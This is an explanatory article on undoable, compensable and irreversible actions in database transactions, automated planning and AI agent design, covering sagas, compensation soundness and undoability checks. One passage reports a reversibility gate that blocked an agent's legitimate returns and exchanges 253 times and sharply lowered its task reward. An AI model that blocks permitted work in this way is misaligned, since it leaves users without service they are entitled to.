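# Undoable and Compensable Actions in Agent Planning and AI Safety

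## What is the difference between undoing an action and compensating for it?

Undoing an action restores the state that existed before it. Compensating for an action means taking a further action that makes up for its effects without restoring the earlier state. Database engineers were drawing this distinction by the early 1980s. It also matters in automated planning, in which an AI program works out a course of action in advance, and in the design of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands, calling online services and sending messages. An agent that can delete, buy and send things will sometimes do so by mistake, and how much damage this does depends on whether the agent can undo the action or compensate for it.

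Suppose a company asks such an agent to prepare a visit to a client. The agent saves a copy of a private planning file, then rewrites the file. It books a hotel room, which it can cancel for a $40 fee. It also emails the client an outline of the visit and mistakenly attaches a note of the lowest price the company would accept. Then the visit is cancelled.

The agent can reverse its edit to the file by copying the saved version back, which restores the original text. The edit is therefore an *undoable action* (here "undoable" always means "can be undone", never "impossible to do"). The agent can also cancel the hotel room, but it loses the $40 and the hotel keeps a record of the booking. The booking is a *compensable action*, meaning that a further step can reach an acceptable state at a bounded cost. That step, in this case the cancellation, is the *compensating action*. The *residue* is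 whatever still differs afterwards from how things would have been without the booking.

No such remedy works for the email. The agent can apologise and ask the client to delete the note, but the client will still know the figure when the two sides next negotiate. Sending it was an *irreversible action*, one whose effects the agent can neither undo nor adequately compensate for. If the email had merely given the wrong arrival time, sending it would have been compensable, because a second email could have corrected the mistake with almost no effort. Whether an action is compensable or irreversible therefore depends on its circumstances, not just on the type of action.

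According to Microsoft's *Recall or replace a sent email*, a help page for Outlook, a sender can recall a message only if both sides have work or school accounts in the same organisation and the recipient has not yet opened it. A message to a client at another company therefore can't be recalled. Between colleagues, the time before the recipient opens the message is the *recovery window*, the period during which the repair is available.

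### States, plans and policies

A *state* is a description of how things stand at some moment, and an *action* is something an agent does that may change it. In classical planning, the simplest form of automated planning, a state is a set of facts. Each action *a* has a list of facts that it adds and a list that it deletes, so that taking it in state *s* produces, in the notation of *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), the new state

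s′ = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a).

Booking the hotel room deletes the fact "the room is free" and adds "the room is booked". Cancelling reverses both changes but also deletes "the $40 is in the account", so the final set of facts is one short of the original. A modeller who had left the money out of the description would have found the two sets identical and concluded that the agent had undone the booking. Anyone who claims that an action is undoable therefore needs to state which facts have to be restored and which don't.

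A classical *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal, while a *policy* is a rule that picks the next action based on the current state. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) draws this distinction in its opening definitions. The difference matters for repair because a fixed plan includes a cancellation only if the planner foresaw the need for one, whereas a policy can respond to a booking that turns out to be wrong.

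Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can find a good policy by trial and error. A *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step, high for good results and low or negative for bad ones. The usual mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process*, which Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines by five things:

- a set of states, S;
- a set of actions, A;
- transition probabilities, P, which give the chance of each next state for a given state and action;
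- a reward function, R;
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time. In the hotel example, R would include the fee as a loss, and P would include the chance that the hotel refuses the cancellation.

"Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. So an agent that undoes an action exactly and returns to state *s* has the same prospects it had when it was first there, less the time and reward the detour used up. After compensation, the agent is in a different state, and the definition doesn't guarantee that its prospects there are as good. A $40 loss may be trivial, but it may rule out the next trip if the travel budget had only $30 to spare.

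### Gray's three kinds of action

The computer scientist Jim Gray set out much of the database vocabulary for this subject. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a *transaction* as a group of actions that together take a system from one consistent state to another, and that either all take effect or have no effect. A transfer between two bank accounts is an example, since a debit without the matching credit would lose money. If the transaction succeeds, it *commits* and its effects last. If it fails or someone cancels it, it *aborts* and the system removes what it had done so far.

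To do that, the system needs a *log*. Each time a transaction changes something, the system records what changed, along with the old and new values. If the transaction aborts, the system uses these entries to restore the old values. Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth and followed back to the entrance. He noted that the string let Theseus retrace his path but did not undo his killing of the Minotaur.

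Gray divided actions into three kinds according to what an abort requires. *Unprotected* actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. *Protected* actions, such as ordinary changes to a database, are ones the system can and must undo. *Real* actions cannot be undone, and Gray's examples were operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings. The system cannot take back banknotes a customer is holding or reverse the effect that moving a control surface has already had on a flight. Gray's rule was that the system should record the real actions it intends to take and perform them only after the transaction has committed.

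Gray also counted commitment itself as a real action. Before a transaction commits, the system can use the log to undo a database change. Afterwards, the only way to alter the effect is to run another transaction. If a firm has underpaid someone, for example, it makes a second payment. Gray called such a correction a *compensating transaction*. He found the same practice in old bookkeeping, where an accountant never alters the books but marks the error and makes a new entry to offset it.

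His longest example is close to the hotel booking above. A travel agent arranges flights, a car and a room for a customer, who thinks of the trip as one transaction. The airline, the rental company and the hotel each regard their own part as finished business. When the customer calls off the trip, the travel agent has no power to abort any of these bookings and has to run a compensating transaction for each. (Database researchers call a sequence of this sort, with separately committed steps and a compensating action for each, a *saga*.)

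Gray's three kinds of action (unprotected, protected and real) do not correspond one-to-one to undoable, compensable and irreversible. Protected actions are undoable, and unprotected ones need no repair. Real actions are those that cannot be undone using the log, and they include both compensable and irreversible ones. A bank that dispenses $100 too much can often charge the excess to the customer's account, but no similar correction can make up for a crashed aircraft. For the travel bookings, Gray added another category, nested transactions, which the system reverses by compensation.

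### Three conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts AI agents' tools into five classes by how far their effects allow recovery, gives three requirements for an agent to undo an action. A complete record of the earlier state must exist. The agent must already have the authority to restore that state without another person stepping in. And no outside party must have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

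The planning file meets all three requirements. The hotel booking meets only the first. Everyone knows the room used to be free, but the reservations register belongs to the hotel, which has since taken the room off the market. The email fails the same two requirements more badly, because undoing it would mean restoring the client's ignorance. A complete record is of little use by itself. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an audit log may meet the first requirement but neither of the others.

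The requirement about outsiders is the easiest to forget, and Gray's paper explains why databases enforce a version of it. Suppose one transaction changes a value, a second reads the new value and commits, and then the first aborts. To undo the first properly, the system would also have to undo the second, which is no longer possible. Databases prevent this by hiding a transaction's changes from all others until it commits. Outside the database, nothing hides changes in this way. An effect that another person, program or transaction has seen or acted on is an *externalised effect*, and restoring the original record does not undo what the others did with it.

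Restoring even a private file to its exact earlier state can do new damage if someone else has edited it since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four variants of a text file that an agent had edited and a second writer had then changed in a different paragraph. In all four, putting back the saved copy restored the original text but erased the second writer's work. A three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to identify the agent's change and remove only that, kept the later work in all four. When the later edit was on the same line as the agent's, the merge changed nothing and left the conflict unresolved. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

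### How usage varies

Papers use these words differently. Gray himself wrote that a committed transaction cannot be undone, but also that compensation undoes the travel bookings. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use "reversible" only for actions with an exact inverse, and class a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee as compensable. They also class a sent email as compensable, because a correction can follow it.

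*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, treats email differently. The study used Anthropic's model Claude to classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls, each a single request by an agent to use some piece of software. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The study describes most agent actions as low-risk and reversible. It only separates reversible actions from irreversible ones, with no category for cases like the hotel booking, so the figure doesn't show how many of the remaining calls would have taken money or effort to repair.

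A single scale can also obscure the difference between undoing and compensating. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that gives each proposed tool call a "reversibility score" between 0 and 1 and blocks those below 0.80. Among the plans it approved, those that relied on an exact inverse scored 1, and those that relied on compensation, with a loss such as a cancellation fee, scored 0.855 or 0.81. The scores reflect the difference, but both kinds of plan pass a test of "reversibility".

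The names of buttons and commands are no more reliable than the terms in papers. "Undo" in a text editor normally restores the earlier text. The "revert" command in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, records a new change that reverses an old one, much as Gray's accountants did. Microsoft explains that Outlook.com waits for up to 30 seconds before sending an email, so its "Undo send" button stops an email that has not yet left, which is neither undoing nor compensating. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) tried to be more candid in an interface they built for supervising agents. It marks each action as reversible, "compensatable" or irreversible, and its rollback window flags effects that the system cannot compensate for automatically.

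### Why the middle class matters

Treating a compensable action as undoable ignores the cost of repair. An agent that treats hotel bookings as undoable has no reason not to book ten rooms and cancel nine, at a cost of $360. Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no better algorithm can avoid the expense. Treating a compensable action as irreversible, on the other hand, stops useful work. In simulated customer service for a shop, the gate built by Kang and colleagues scored returns and exchanges of delivered goods as irreversible and blocked one model's attempts at them 253 times. That model's average task reward in the shop fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues call the refusals a plausible explanation for such losses, though they did not check which of the blocked calls would have done harm. Some of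 the blocked calls were probably attempts at repair, since returning an item is the ordinary way to compensate for a mistaken purchase.

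## What does a compensating action guarantee?

A compensating action guarantees a consistent state, meaning one that obeys the system's rules, such as "no flight has more reservations than seats". It does not guarantee the state that would have existed without the original action. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) states this limit and then examines when a system can guarantee more, which depends on what other transactions did between the action and its compensation.

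### Sagas

A database usually locks the data that an unfinished transaction is using, so a transaction that runs for hours can delay many short ones. In *SAGAS* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of shorter ones. Each step commits and releases its data as soon as it finishes. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions make up for the ones that completed.

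Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, wrote out the permitted sequences formally. A saga that succeeds runs as

T1, T2, …, Tn.

A saga that fails after its kth step has committed runs as

T1, T2, …, Tk, CTk, …, CT2, CT1,

where CTk is the compensating transaction for Tk. A step that fails while it is still running needs no compensating transaction, because the database can abort it in the ordinary way.

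The compensations run in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones. *A trace semantics for long-running transactions* (Butler, Hoare and Ferreira, 2005) describes a shop that deducts an order from its stock records, then packs the goods and books a courier while it checks the customer's credit. If the credit check fails, the shop cancels the courier and unpacks whatever it has packed before adding the goods back to the stock records. If it updated the records first, they would temporarily list goods as available while they were still in a parcel.

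Running the compensations is *backward recovery*. In *forward recovery*, the system saves its progress and, after a failure, continues from the last saved point. This suits a computer crash, since the customer still wants the order, but not a failed credit check, which would probably fail again. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues built a system that does both, described in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* (2025). After a crash, it resumes after the last completed step, and when an error makes the task impossible, it runs the compensations. In their experience, 90% of the code in a business application handles errors and crashes.

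In the standard saga model, the final step, Tn, has no compensating transaction, because the whole saga commits when Tn does and no one can call it off after that. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham also describe a variant that adds a compensating transaction, CTn, so that someone can still call off the saga after the final step. The system must then keep the information that the compensating transactions need, which it would otherwise discard when the saga commits.

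Because sagas free data early, other transactions can read the results of a saga that later fails. A second customer of the shop may find an item out of stock because of an order that fails its credit check a minute later. The compensation puts the item back in the records, but the second customer may have left by then. Stonebraker and colleagues compared sagas with the older method of running the whole task as one transaction, on an online shop's workload. The single transaction performed better when few tasks competed for the same data, while sagas got more work done when many tasks competed or the steps were long.

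### Transactions that depend on the original

Korth and colleagues call any transaction that has read T's externalised effects a *dependent transaction* of T. To remove every trace of T, a database would also have to abort T's dependent transactions, then the transactions that had read their results, and so on. This *cascading abort* can spread to any number of transactions that had no errors of their own.

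The usual safeguard is to hide a transaction's changes until it commits and then treat them as permanent. Korth and colleagues describe two kinds of case in which this is too strict. Engineers who work on a design for weeks need to see each other's unfinished parts. A transaction may also commit without any system fault, but later be found to be one that should never have happened. Compensation deals with both cases by removing a transaction's effects while keeping the work of the transactions that depend on it.

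Choosing a compensating action can require policy decisions that can't be derived from a log of old and new values. Suppose a customer returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have caused the shop to order more stock from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop has to decide whether to give a refund or store credit, whether to cancel its order with the supplier, and whether to keep the customer on the list.

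Korth and colleagues do, however, set three general constraints on a compensating transaction CT:

- If nothing else happened to an item of data between T and CT, the two must cancel exactly and leave the item as it was.
- Other transactions must see the data either as it was before CT or as it is after CT has finished, never half repaired.
- If the dependent transactions made some condition true, and undoing T does not make it false, CT must not make it false either.

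The first constraint implies that compensation is just an undo when no other transaction has read what T wrote, which matches Waghmare and Sufi's condition about outsiders. When other transactions have read it, the right compensation may be quite different from an undo. For example, when a passenger cancels a flight, the compensating transaction may also move someone from the waiting list to the confirmed list.

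Once a compensating transaction begins, it must finish. Until T commits, it can be either committed or aborted. CT exists to reverse that choice, and Korth and colleagues see no sense in allowing a further reversal. Users therefore can't abort CT, and the system must not abort it to break a deadlock, in which transactions are stuck waiting for each other. If the computer crashes after the log has recorded the start of CT, the system should resume CT rather than roll it back. It must also avoid repeating any part of CT, since subtracting the same $100 twice would create a new error. Korth and colleagues suggest a logging method called ARIES, which prevents such repeats by recording each undo as it happens.

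### Soundness

The strongest guarantee that Korth and colleagues define is *soundness*. Let S be the state at the start, and let X be the history of what then happened: the operations of T, of its dependents and of CT, in order. Write X(S) for the final state. The history X is sound if the dependent transactions, running from S without T or CT, could have produced a history Y such that

X(S) = Y(S).

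In the database, at least, a sound compensation leaves no residue.

The dependents need not do the same things in Y as they did in X, because without T they might read different values and behave differently. Korth and colleagues therefore treat each transaction as a program, which can contain conditional instructions, rather than as a fixed list of reads and writes. A list of what a program did in one situation is not enough to work out what it would have done in another. Sometimes no Y exists. For example, if T opens an account and a dependent transaction pays money into it, the payment could not have happened without T, so no compensation for T can be sound while the payment stands.

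Two operations *commute* if the result is the same whichever comes first. According to one theorem in the paper, the history is sound if every operation of the dependent transactions commutes with every operation of CT. The operations of CT can then be moved earlier, past one operation of the dependents at a time, without changing the final state. Once CT stands directly after T, the two cancel, and only the operations of the dependents are left.

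Korth and colleagues illustrate the theorem with addition and subtraction:

- T adds 2 to *a*.
- A dependent transaction reads *b* and adds its value to *a*.
- CT subtracts 2 from *a*.

If *a* starts at 10 and *b* is 3, T raises *a* to 12, the dependent transaction adds *b* to make it 15, and CT subtracts 2 to leave 13, the same value *a* would have had without T and CT. Restoring the old value of *a* from a log would have put it back to 10 and lost the 3 that the dependent transaction had added.

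Some arithmetic is harder to reverse after later changes. Stonebraker and colleagues mention an employee who gets a 10% raise and then, from someone else, a $5 raise, before the first raise turns out to be a mistake. If the salary was $1,000, it is now $1,105. Subtracting the $100 that the first raise added gives the correct salary, $1,005. Dividing by 1.1, the obvious way to reverse a 10% raise, gives $1,004.55, because dividing and adding do not commute. The compensating action also has to apply to the right people. If a company gives everyone in its toy department a raise and then withdraws it, someone who joined the department in the meantime should not get a pay cut.

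Korth and colleagues stress that the dependent transaction in their example contains no "if". Suppose it had added 3 to *a* only if *a* was above 11. With T, it would have found 12 and added 3, and the compensating subtraction of 2 would have left 13. Without T, it would have found 10 and added nothing, leaving 10. The final values differ, even though adding 3 and subtracting 2 still commute, because the test reads *a*, and reading *a* before a subtraction gives a different answer from reading it afterwards.

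### The airline example

An airline flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are reserved, and the airline has so far rejected 10 requests. The reservation program accepts a request if there are enough seats for the whole party, and otherwise adds 1 to the count of rejections. Korth and colleagues follow three transactions:

| Event | Seats reserved | Requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 10 |
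| A party of 5 reserves | 100 | 10 |
| A party of 3 asks for seats and is refused | 100 | 11 |
| The party of 5 cancels | 95 | 11 |

Without the first booking, the airline would have accepted the party of 3, and the figures would have been 98 and 10. The history is therefore not sound. With only 80 seats taken at the start, both parties would have fitted, and the cancellation would have left 83 reserved, just as if the party of 5 had never booked.

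Korth and colleagues nevertheless call the result intuitively acceptable. The cancellation reverses the first booking's change to the seat count but keeps the dependent transaction's change to the count of rejections. The flight isn't overbooked, and the records are accurate. But the airline has lost three passengers it turned out to have room for, and they may have paid more to fly with someone else. With a waiting list, the cancellation could have given them their seats.

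Stonebraker and colleagues set a stricter standard. They count the outcome of backing out a task as correct only if it matches the result of restoring the data to its state when the task began and then rerunning everyone else's steps. By that standard, the flight should end with 98 seats reserved. They note that compensation alone does not guarantee this, and that a system would need to save its complete state and be able to restore it. Even then, restoring the database does not reverse events outside it. If the three passengers have already bought tickets from another airline, rerunning their request would reserve seats they no longer want.

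### Weaker guarantees

Since full soundness is often out of reach, Korth and colleagues define a looser version. It replaces "equal to" with some other relation R between two states. A history X is *R-sound* if the dependent transactions alone could have produced a history Y such that Y(S) stands in the relation R to X(S). The relations they have in mind take a condition Q that matters to the application and require that

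if Q is true in Y(S), then Q is true in X(S).

R-soundness here requires that if condition Q would have held without the original action and its compensation, it also holds with them. The airline history passes when Q is "reservations do not exceed seats", because both reservation totals, 98 and 95, are below the 100 seats. It fails when Q is "the airline has rejected no more than 10 requests". The value of R-soundness therefore depends on who chooses Q, and the airline would probably choose differently from the passengers it refused.

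R-soundness can hold even when a dependent transaction takes a different path because of T. In one of the paper's examples, T changes *a* by 1, and a dependent transaction then compares *a* with 5 to decide whether to subtract 2 or 10 from *b*. T can change the result of the comparison, so the final value of *b* may differ by 8, but *b* never becomes negative because the transaction subtracts only if *b* is large enough.

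Compensation can fail this weaker test too. *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems* (Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava, 2001) gives an example with two databases and a rule that *a* and *b* must both be greater than *c*. At the start, *a* and *b* are 5 and *c* is 4. A first transaction tries to lower *b* and *c* by 1 each. It lowers *b* to 4, and a second transaction copies that value into *a*. Then the database that holds *c* aborts its part, so the first transaction compensates by raising *b* back to 5. This undoes all of the first transaction's changes, but *a* is still 4, which is no longer greater than *c*.

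Zhang and colleagues respond by requiring that, between a step and its compensation, no part of another transaction that spans several databases touches the data that the step wrote. This protects the rule about *a*, *b* and *c*, but it makes other transactions wait, which is what sagas were meant to avoid. Korth and colleagues face the same trade-off. They describe the conditions of their theorems on R-soundness as quite severe and accept that many practical transactions don't meet them. They advise showing unfinished results only to transactions that do, and making the others wait.

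### The order of steps

A standard saga needs a compensating transaction for every step except the last. Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues relaxed this requirement in 1990 by allowing compensable and non-compensable steps in the same transaction. They also allowed one step to replace another when more than one database could do the job. In *A transaction model for multidatabase systems* (1992), Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues used both retrying and compensation for recovery. Zhang and colleagues credit Mehrotra's group with working out which combinations of steps are safe.

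A step is *retriable* if it is certain to commit after a finite number of attempts. Depositing money in a bank account is retriable because accounts usually have no upper limit, but withdrawing money is not, because the account may be empty. A step that is neither compensable nor retriable is a *pivot*. Zhang and colleagues give the example of buying a non-refundable plane ticket, because the buyer can't return it and there may never be one available.

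The safe order is to commit the compensable steps first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. If any step up to and including the pivot fails, the system can compensate for the steps already taken. Once the pivot has committed, the system can no longer back out, but every remaining step is certain to succeed eventually, so it can finish the task. The basic rule allows only one pivot, because a second could fail after the first has committed. For example, a traveller who buys a non-refundable ticket out and then finds no tickets home can neither complete the trip nor recover the money.

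The rule explains why a bank transfer should begin with the withdrawal. If the deposit then fails, the bank can put the money back. If the deposit came first and the withdrawal failed, the recipient might already have spent the money, and taking it back would overdraw the account. Zhang and colleagues therefore class the withdrawal as compensable and the deposit as retriable but not compensable. Stonebraker and colleagues disagree, arguing that electronic transfers can always be reversed because a subtraction can always undo an addition. That is true only if something stops the recipient from spending the money first. Zhang and colleagues grant that a conventional distributed database can ensure this, but independent banks, each running its own transactions, have no such control over one another.

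Alternative steps make the rule more flexible. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a travel agent pays for a flight from either of two accounts, buys a non-refundable ticket, and then rents a car or, if that fails, books a seat in a limousine. A failed car rental no longer ruins the plan. But the plan is fully safe only if the last alternative is certain to succeed, and a limousine booking is not, because limousines can sell out.

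Stonebraker and colleagues recommend the simpler rule of putting any irreversible step last and treating whatever comes after it as a separate task. If a customer returns goods after delivery, for example, the return is a new workflow with its own steps. This is close to Gray's advice to delay real actions until the transaction has committed. The rule avoids the assumption that later steps will always succeed, but gives up the guarantee that they will follow.

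Either rule protects against the failure of other steps, but not when the irreversible step was itself the mistake, as with the email that revealed the company's lowest price.

### When the compensation fails

All of these results assume that compensation works. In Chrysanthis and Ramamritham's model, it is an axiom that if a saga aborts, the compensating transaction of every committed step commits. Zhang and colleagues assume that a compensating transaction will succeed if the system keeps retrying it, a requirement known as *persistence of compensation*. In effect, both treat every compensation as retriable. If a compensation can fail permanently, its step isn't really compensable, and placing that step before the pivot is not safe.

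To prove that a failed transaction has no overall effect, Butler and colleagues also assume that an action followed by its compensation is equivalent to no action at all. They know this is unrealistic, having already described compensation as restoring only an "acceptable approximation" of the earlier state. In one of their examples, a bookshop that has charged for an out-of-print book refunds the money and sends a letter of apology, which is not equivalent to never having charged the customer. They advise engineers to make sure that failures with unsatisfactory compensations are rare.

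Persistent retrying works against temporary problems such as a lost connection, but it can go wrong when the compensation relies on an outside service. Suppose a shop asks a payment company for a refund and gets no reply. The shop can't tell whether the request or the reply was lost. Sending the request again is safe if the service is *idempotent*, meaning it carries out a repeated request only once. If it isn't, Stonebraker and colleagues suggest checking the balance. If the balance hasn't changed, the shop can ask again. If it has changed by the expected amount, the refund has gone through. If it has changed by any other amount, the shop can't know what happened, and a person has to find out.

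Retrying a compensation does not help if the obstacle persists. If the recipient of a mistaken deposit has spent the money, a compensation that must not take the account below zero will keep failing until someone deposits more. Compensations run in reverse order, so those for the saga's earlier steps have to wait, and the deadline for cancelling a hotel room may pass in the meantime.

Stonebraker and colleagues list four sensible responses to a failed step: retry it, back out, try an alternative, or hand the problem to a person. They say doing nothing is never reasonable, because it leaves the data inconsistent. When the failed step is itself a compensation, backing out is no longer an option. If retrying can't work either, the remaining options are to try an alternative or hand the problem to a person. For example, the bank could record the missing money as a debt and try to collect it from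 the customer. That would make the accounts consistent again, but collecting the debt might cost more than the deposit was worth.

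## How can a planner work out whether an action can be undone?

In a saga, a programmer writes the compensating action for each step in advance. A planner can instead treat the state before an action as a goal and search for a sequence of actions that leads back to it.

One reason to run such a search is to avoid *dead ends*, states from which an agent can no longer reach its goal. An agent can always reverse an undoable action, so only actions that can't be undone can lead it into a dead end. Undoability can also serve as a safety rule. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) mentions a controller for autonomous spacecraft that was allowed to take actions that weren't undoable only to repair failures.

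### Invertible and undoable actions

Much of this research uses STRIPS, a planning language from 1971. A STRIPS task has a set of facts, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. Each action has the add and delete lists described earlier and *preconditions*, which are facts that must be true before the agent can take the action. In basic STRIPS, preconditions and goals can require facts to be true but can't require them to be false.

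Write *a*(*s*) for the state that action *a* produces from state *s*. The action is undoable in *s* if there is a sequence of actions π such that

π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*.

Daum and colleagues build three properties on this idea:

- An action is *invertible* if a single further action reverses it. A robot that moves from one room to another can simply move back.
- An action is *undoable* if some sequence of actions reverses it in every state where the agent could take it, counting only states the agent can actually reach.
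- An action is *universally undoable* if the same holds in every state that satisfies its preconditions, including states that could never occur.

Undoing an action may take more than one step, as in ZenoTravel, a benchmark about planes and passengers. A flight from one city to another lowers the plane's fuel by one level. Flying straight back would lower it again, so the flight is not invertible. But the plane can refuel in the second city, fly back and refuel in the first, which restores its original location and fuel level. The flight is therefore universally undoable.

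The difference between the second and third properties affects the results. In a benchmark about a robot bartender, the robot can undo putting down a glass by picking it up again. But the description also allows an impossible state in which the glass is both in the robot's hand and on the table. From there, putting the glass down and picking it up leaves it only in the hand, so putting down a glass is not universally undoable. Daum and colleagues test the universal property anyway, because it is difficult to find out which states are reachable. They then rule out as many impossible states as they can.

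### Searching from every outcome at once

The obvious test, searching for a way back from every state in which the agent could take the action, soon becomes impossible because *n* true-or-false facts give 2ⁿ combinations. In experiments by Daum and colleagues, an average of 174 such facts were relevant to each test, which gives more than 10⁵² states.

They turned the question into a problem for *contingent planning*, in which the planner starts without knowing exactly what state it is in and produces a plan that branches according to what the agent observes. Their construction works as follows:

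1. The planner starts from all the possible outcomes of the action together. It knows the facts that the action's preconditions and effects settle, but any other fact may be true or false.
2. For each fact that the action leaves alone, the construction adds a permanent note of whether it was true or false beforehand. It also adds a marker meaning "this fact has its earlier value". Any step that changes the fact updates the marker.
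3. The goal is for the action's preconditions to be true again and for every marker to be on.
4. Along the way, the agent can observe any of the facts that the action left alone and choose its next step accordingly.

Some actions overwrite a fact whose earlier value their preconditions don't specify. For example, an agent might set a switch to "on" whether or not it was already on. Daum and colleagues create a separate planning problem for each combination of earlier values and prove that the action is universally undoable exactly when all these problems have solutions. The agent has to know what it overwrote to use the right solution, which is why Waghmare and Sufi's first condition for an undo was a complete record of the earlier state.

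The plan needs branches because the right way to undo an action can depend on facts the action didn't change. In a satellite benchmark, switching an instrument off and on again loses its calibration. To undo switching it off, the satellite has to turn towards a calibration target, recalibrate, and turn back to wherever it was pointing. The planner took more than four minutes to find a plan with 20 ordinary actions and 6 observations.

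These definitions assume that the agent starts its repair immediately and that nobody else changes anything in the meantime, so they don't cover the dependent transactions for which Korth and colleagues developed soundness.

### Rectifiable actions

Sometimes an action cannot be undone because it adds a fact that no action can delete, even though the fact is harmless. In a benchmark about watching a film, rewinding the film adds the fact "the movie is rewound", which no action deletes, so rewinding is not undoable. Rewinding also deletes the fact "the counter is at zero", but the agent can restore this fact by resetting the counter. Everything that was true before the rewinding is then true again, along with one extra fact.

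Daum and colleagues call an action *rectifiable* if the agent can always get back to a state that contains at least the earlier facts:

π(*a*(*s*)) ⊇ *s*.

This is the closest that STRIPS planning comes to a compensable action, since the agent reaches a state that is good enough but not identical. It rests on the assumption that a state with more true facts is always at least as good. That is correct for reaching goals, because no precondition or goal in basic STRIPS requires a fact to be false, so any plan that worked before will still work when extra facts are true.

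The test can miss a harm that the modeller describes as an added fact, so it is only safe if the modeller describes every harm as the loss of something good. Suppose the modeller describes the email that revealed a company's lowest price to its client as adding "the client knows the price" and deleting nothing. Every earlier fact is still true after the agent sends it, so the email counts as rectifiable without any repair. If the modeller had instead written that the email deletes "the price is secret", no action could restore that fact, and the email would not be rectifiable. Costs raise the same problem, because a modeller can describe a $40 cost as adding "the company owes $40" or as deleting "the $40 is in the account".

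Rectifiability can also be too strict. Cancelling the hotel room leaves the account $40 short, so the booking isn't rectifiable unless the model includes a way to earn the money back. Most travellers would still consider the matter settled, but the definition doesn't allow for an acceptable loss. It sets no limit, either, on how long or expensive the plan for restoring the original state can be.

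### Tests on benchmarks and cloud servers

Daum and colleagues ran their rectifiability test on 35 domains from planning competitions held between 1998 and 2014. They first set aside actions that passed a simple one-step test, then sampled up to 50 of each remaining type, which gave 48,800 planning problems. The planner had ten minutes for each.

In 9 of the domains, every action passed the one-step test. In 4 more, the planner found longer repairs, most of them in under a second. In 17, it proved that many actions were not universally rectifiable. In another 4, it added little or nothing to the one-step test, and in the last domain the problems were too large for it to read. For 99% of the negative answers, the planner proved before searching that no repair existed. On harder cases, it mostly ran out of time or memory.

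The test could also wrongly report that an action cannot be undone. In one domain, every action is undoable in the states that can occur, but the test rejected many actions because it had not excluded all the impossible states.

An action that is rectifiable in only some states may still be safe in the agent's current state. To find such cases, Daum and colleagues let the planner abandon a branch and take a penalty. This produced partial repairs for five types of action. For four types, the repair worked in half of the cases the planner distinguished, and for the fifth it worked in three out of four. They consider this kind of check arguably the most useful in practice, and the one most in need of better methods.

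Their most realistic test came from cloud computing, where administrators control rented servers by sending commands to the provider. In *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013) observe that many administrators have no protection against mistakes. For example, someone who accidentally deletes a virtual disk loses all its data. Weber and colleagues proposed checking commands against an abstract model of their effects. They modelled 35 operations from Amazon's cloud service, such as starting a virtual machine or attaching a disk to it.

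Their own checker tested all the operations in about 3 seconds. It saved time by ignoring most of the facts, so it could have missed a state in which an operation was not undoable. It missed none in this model, but it raised false alarms until someone added preconditions that the model had left implicit. For instance, the model did not specify that a stopped machine has no network address, so the checker tested the "start" command in states that could not occur. Daum and colleagues' method took about 15 seconds and classified every operation correctly, with or without the added preconditions. Only the operation that creates an "autoscaling group" was not undoable, and a second test, which took 16 to 17 seconds, showed that it was rectifiable.

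### One reverse plan for every state

An undo plan with branches requires the agent to inspect its surroundings to choose a branch. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, proposed a simpler guarantee called *uniform reversibility*. An action has this property if one fixed sequence of actions, its *reverse plan*, undoes it in every state under consideration. For example, unloading a parcel from a truck reverses loading it, whatever else is going on.

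*Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) considers actions that change only the variables in their preconditions. It proves that such an action has a single reverse plan that works in all states exactly when it has a reverse plan that involves only those variables. The preconditions specify the values those variables had before the action. A plan that changed any other variable could not restore its original value in every case, and a plan that relied on one would sometimes fail. A planner can therefore ignore all other variables when it searches for a reverse plan.

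They illustrate this with a truck that drives from A to B on a one-way road. If there are roads from B to C and from C to A, driving back to A through C is a reverse plan. Suppose the modeller then adds a rule that a truck can enter a location only if that location is free. The reverse plan now works only in states where C is free. Since the preconditions for driving from A to B do not mention C, this plan no longer reverses the drive in every state.

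### When outcomes are uncertain

Actions in the examples so far have a single outcome. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extended the definitions to actions with several possible outcomes. An action is *weakly reversible* if, after each outcome, events can lead back to the earlier state. It is *strongly reversible* if the agent has a policy that always returns to that state eventually.

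"Eventually" assumes *fairness*, which means that if the agent repeats an action forever, each of its possible outcomes will keep occurring. The assumption is reasonable for a connection that sometimes drops, but false for a refund request to a shop that has gone out of business.

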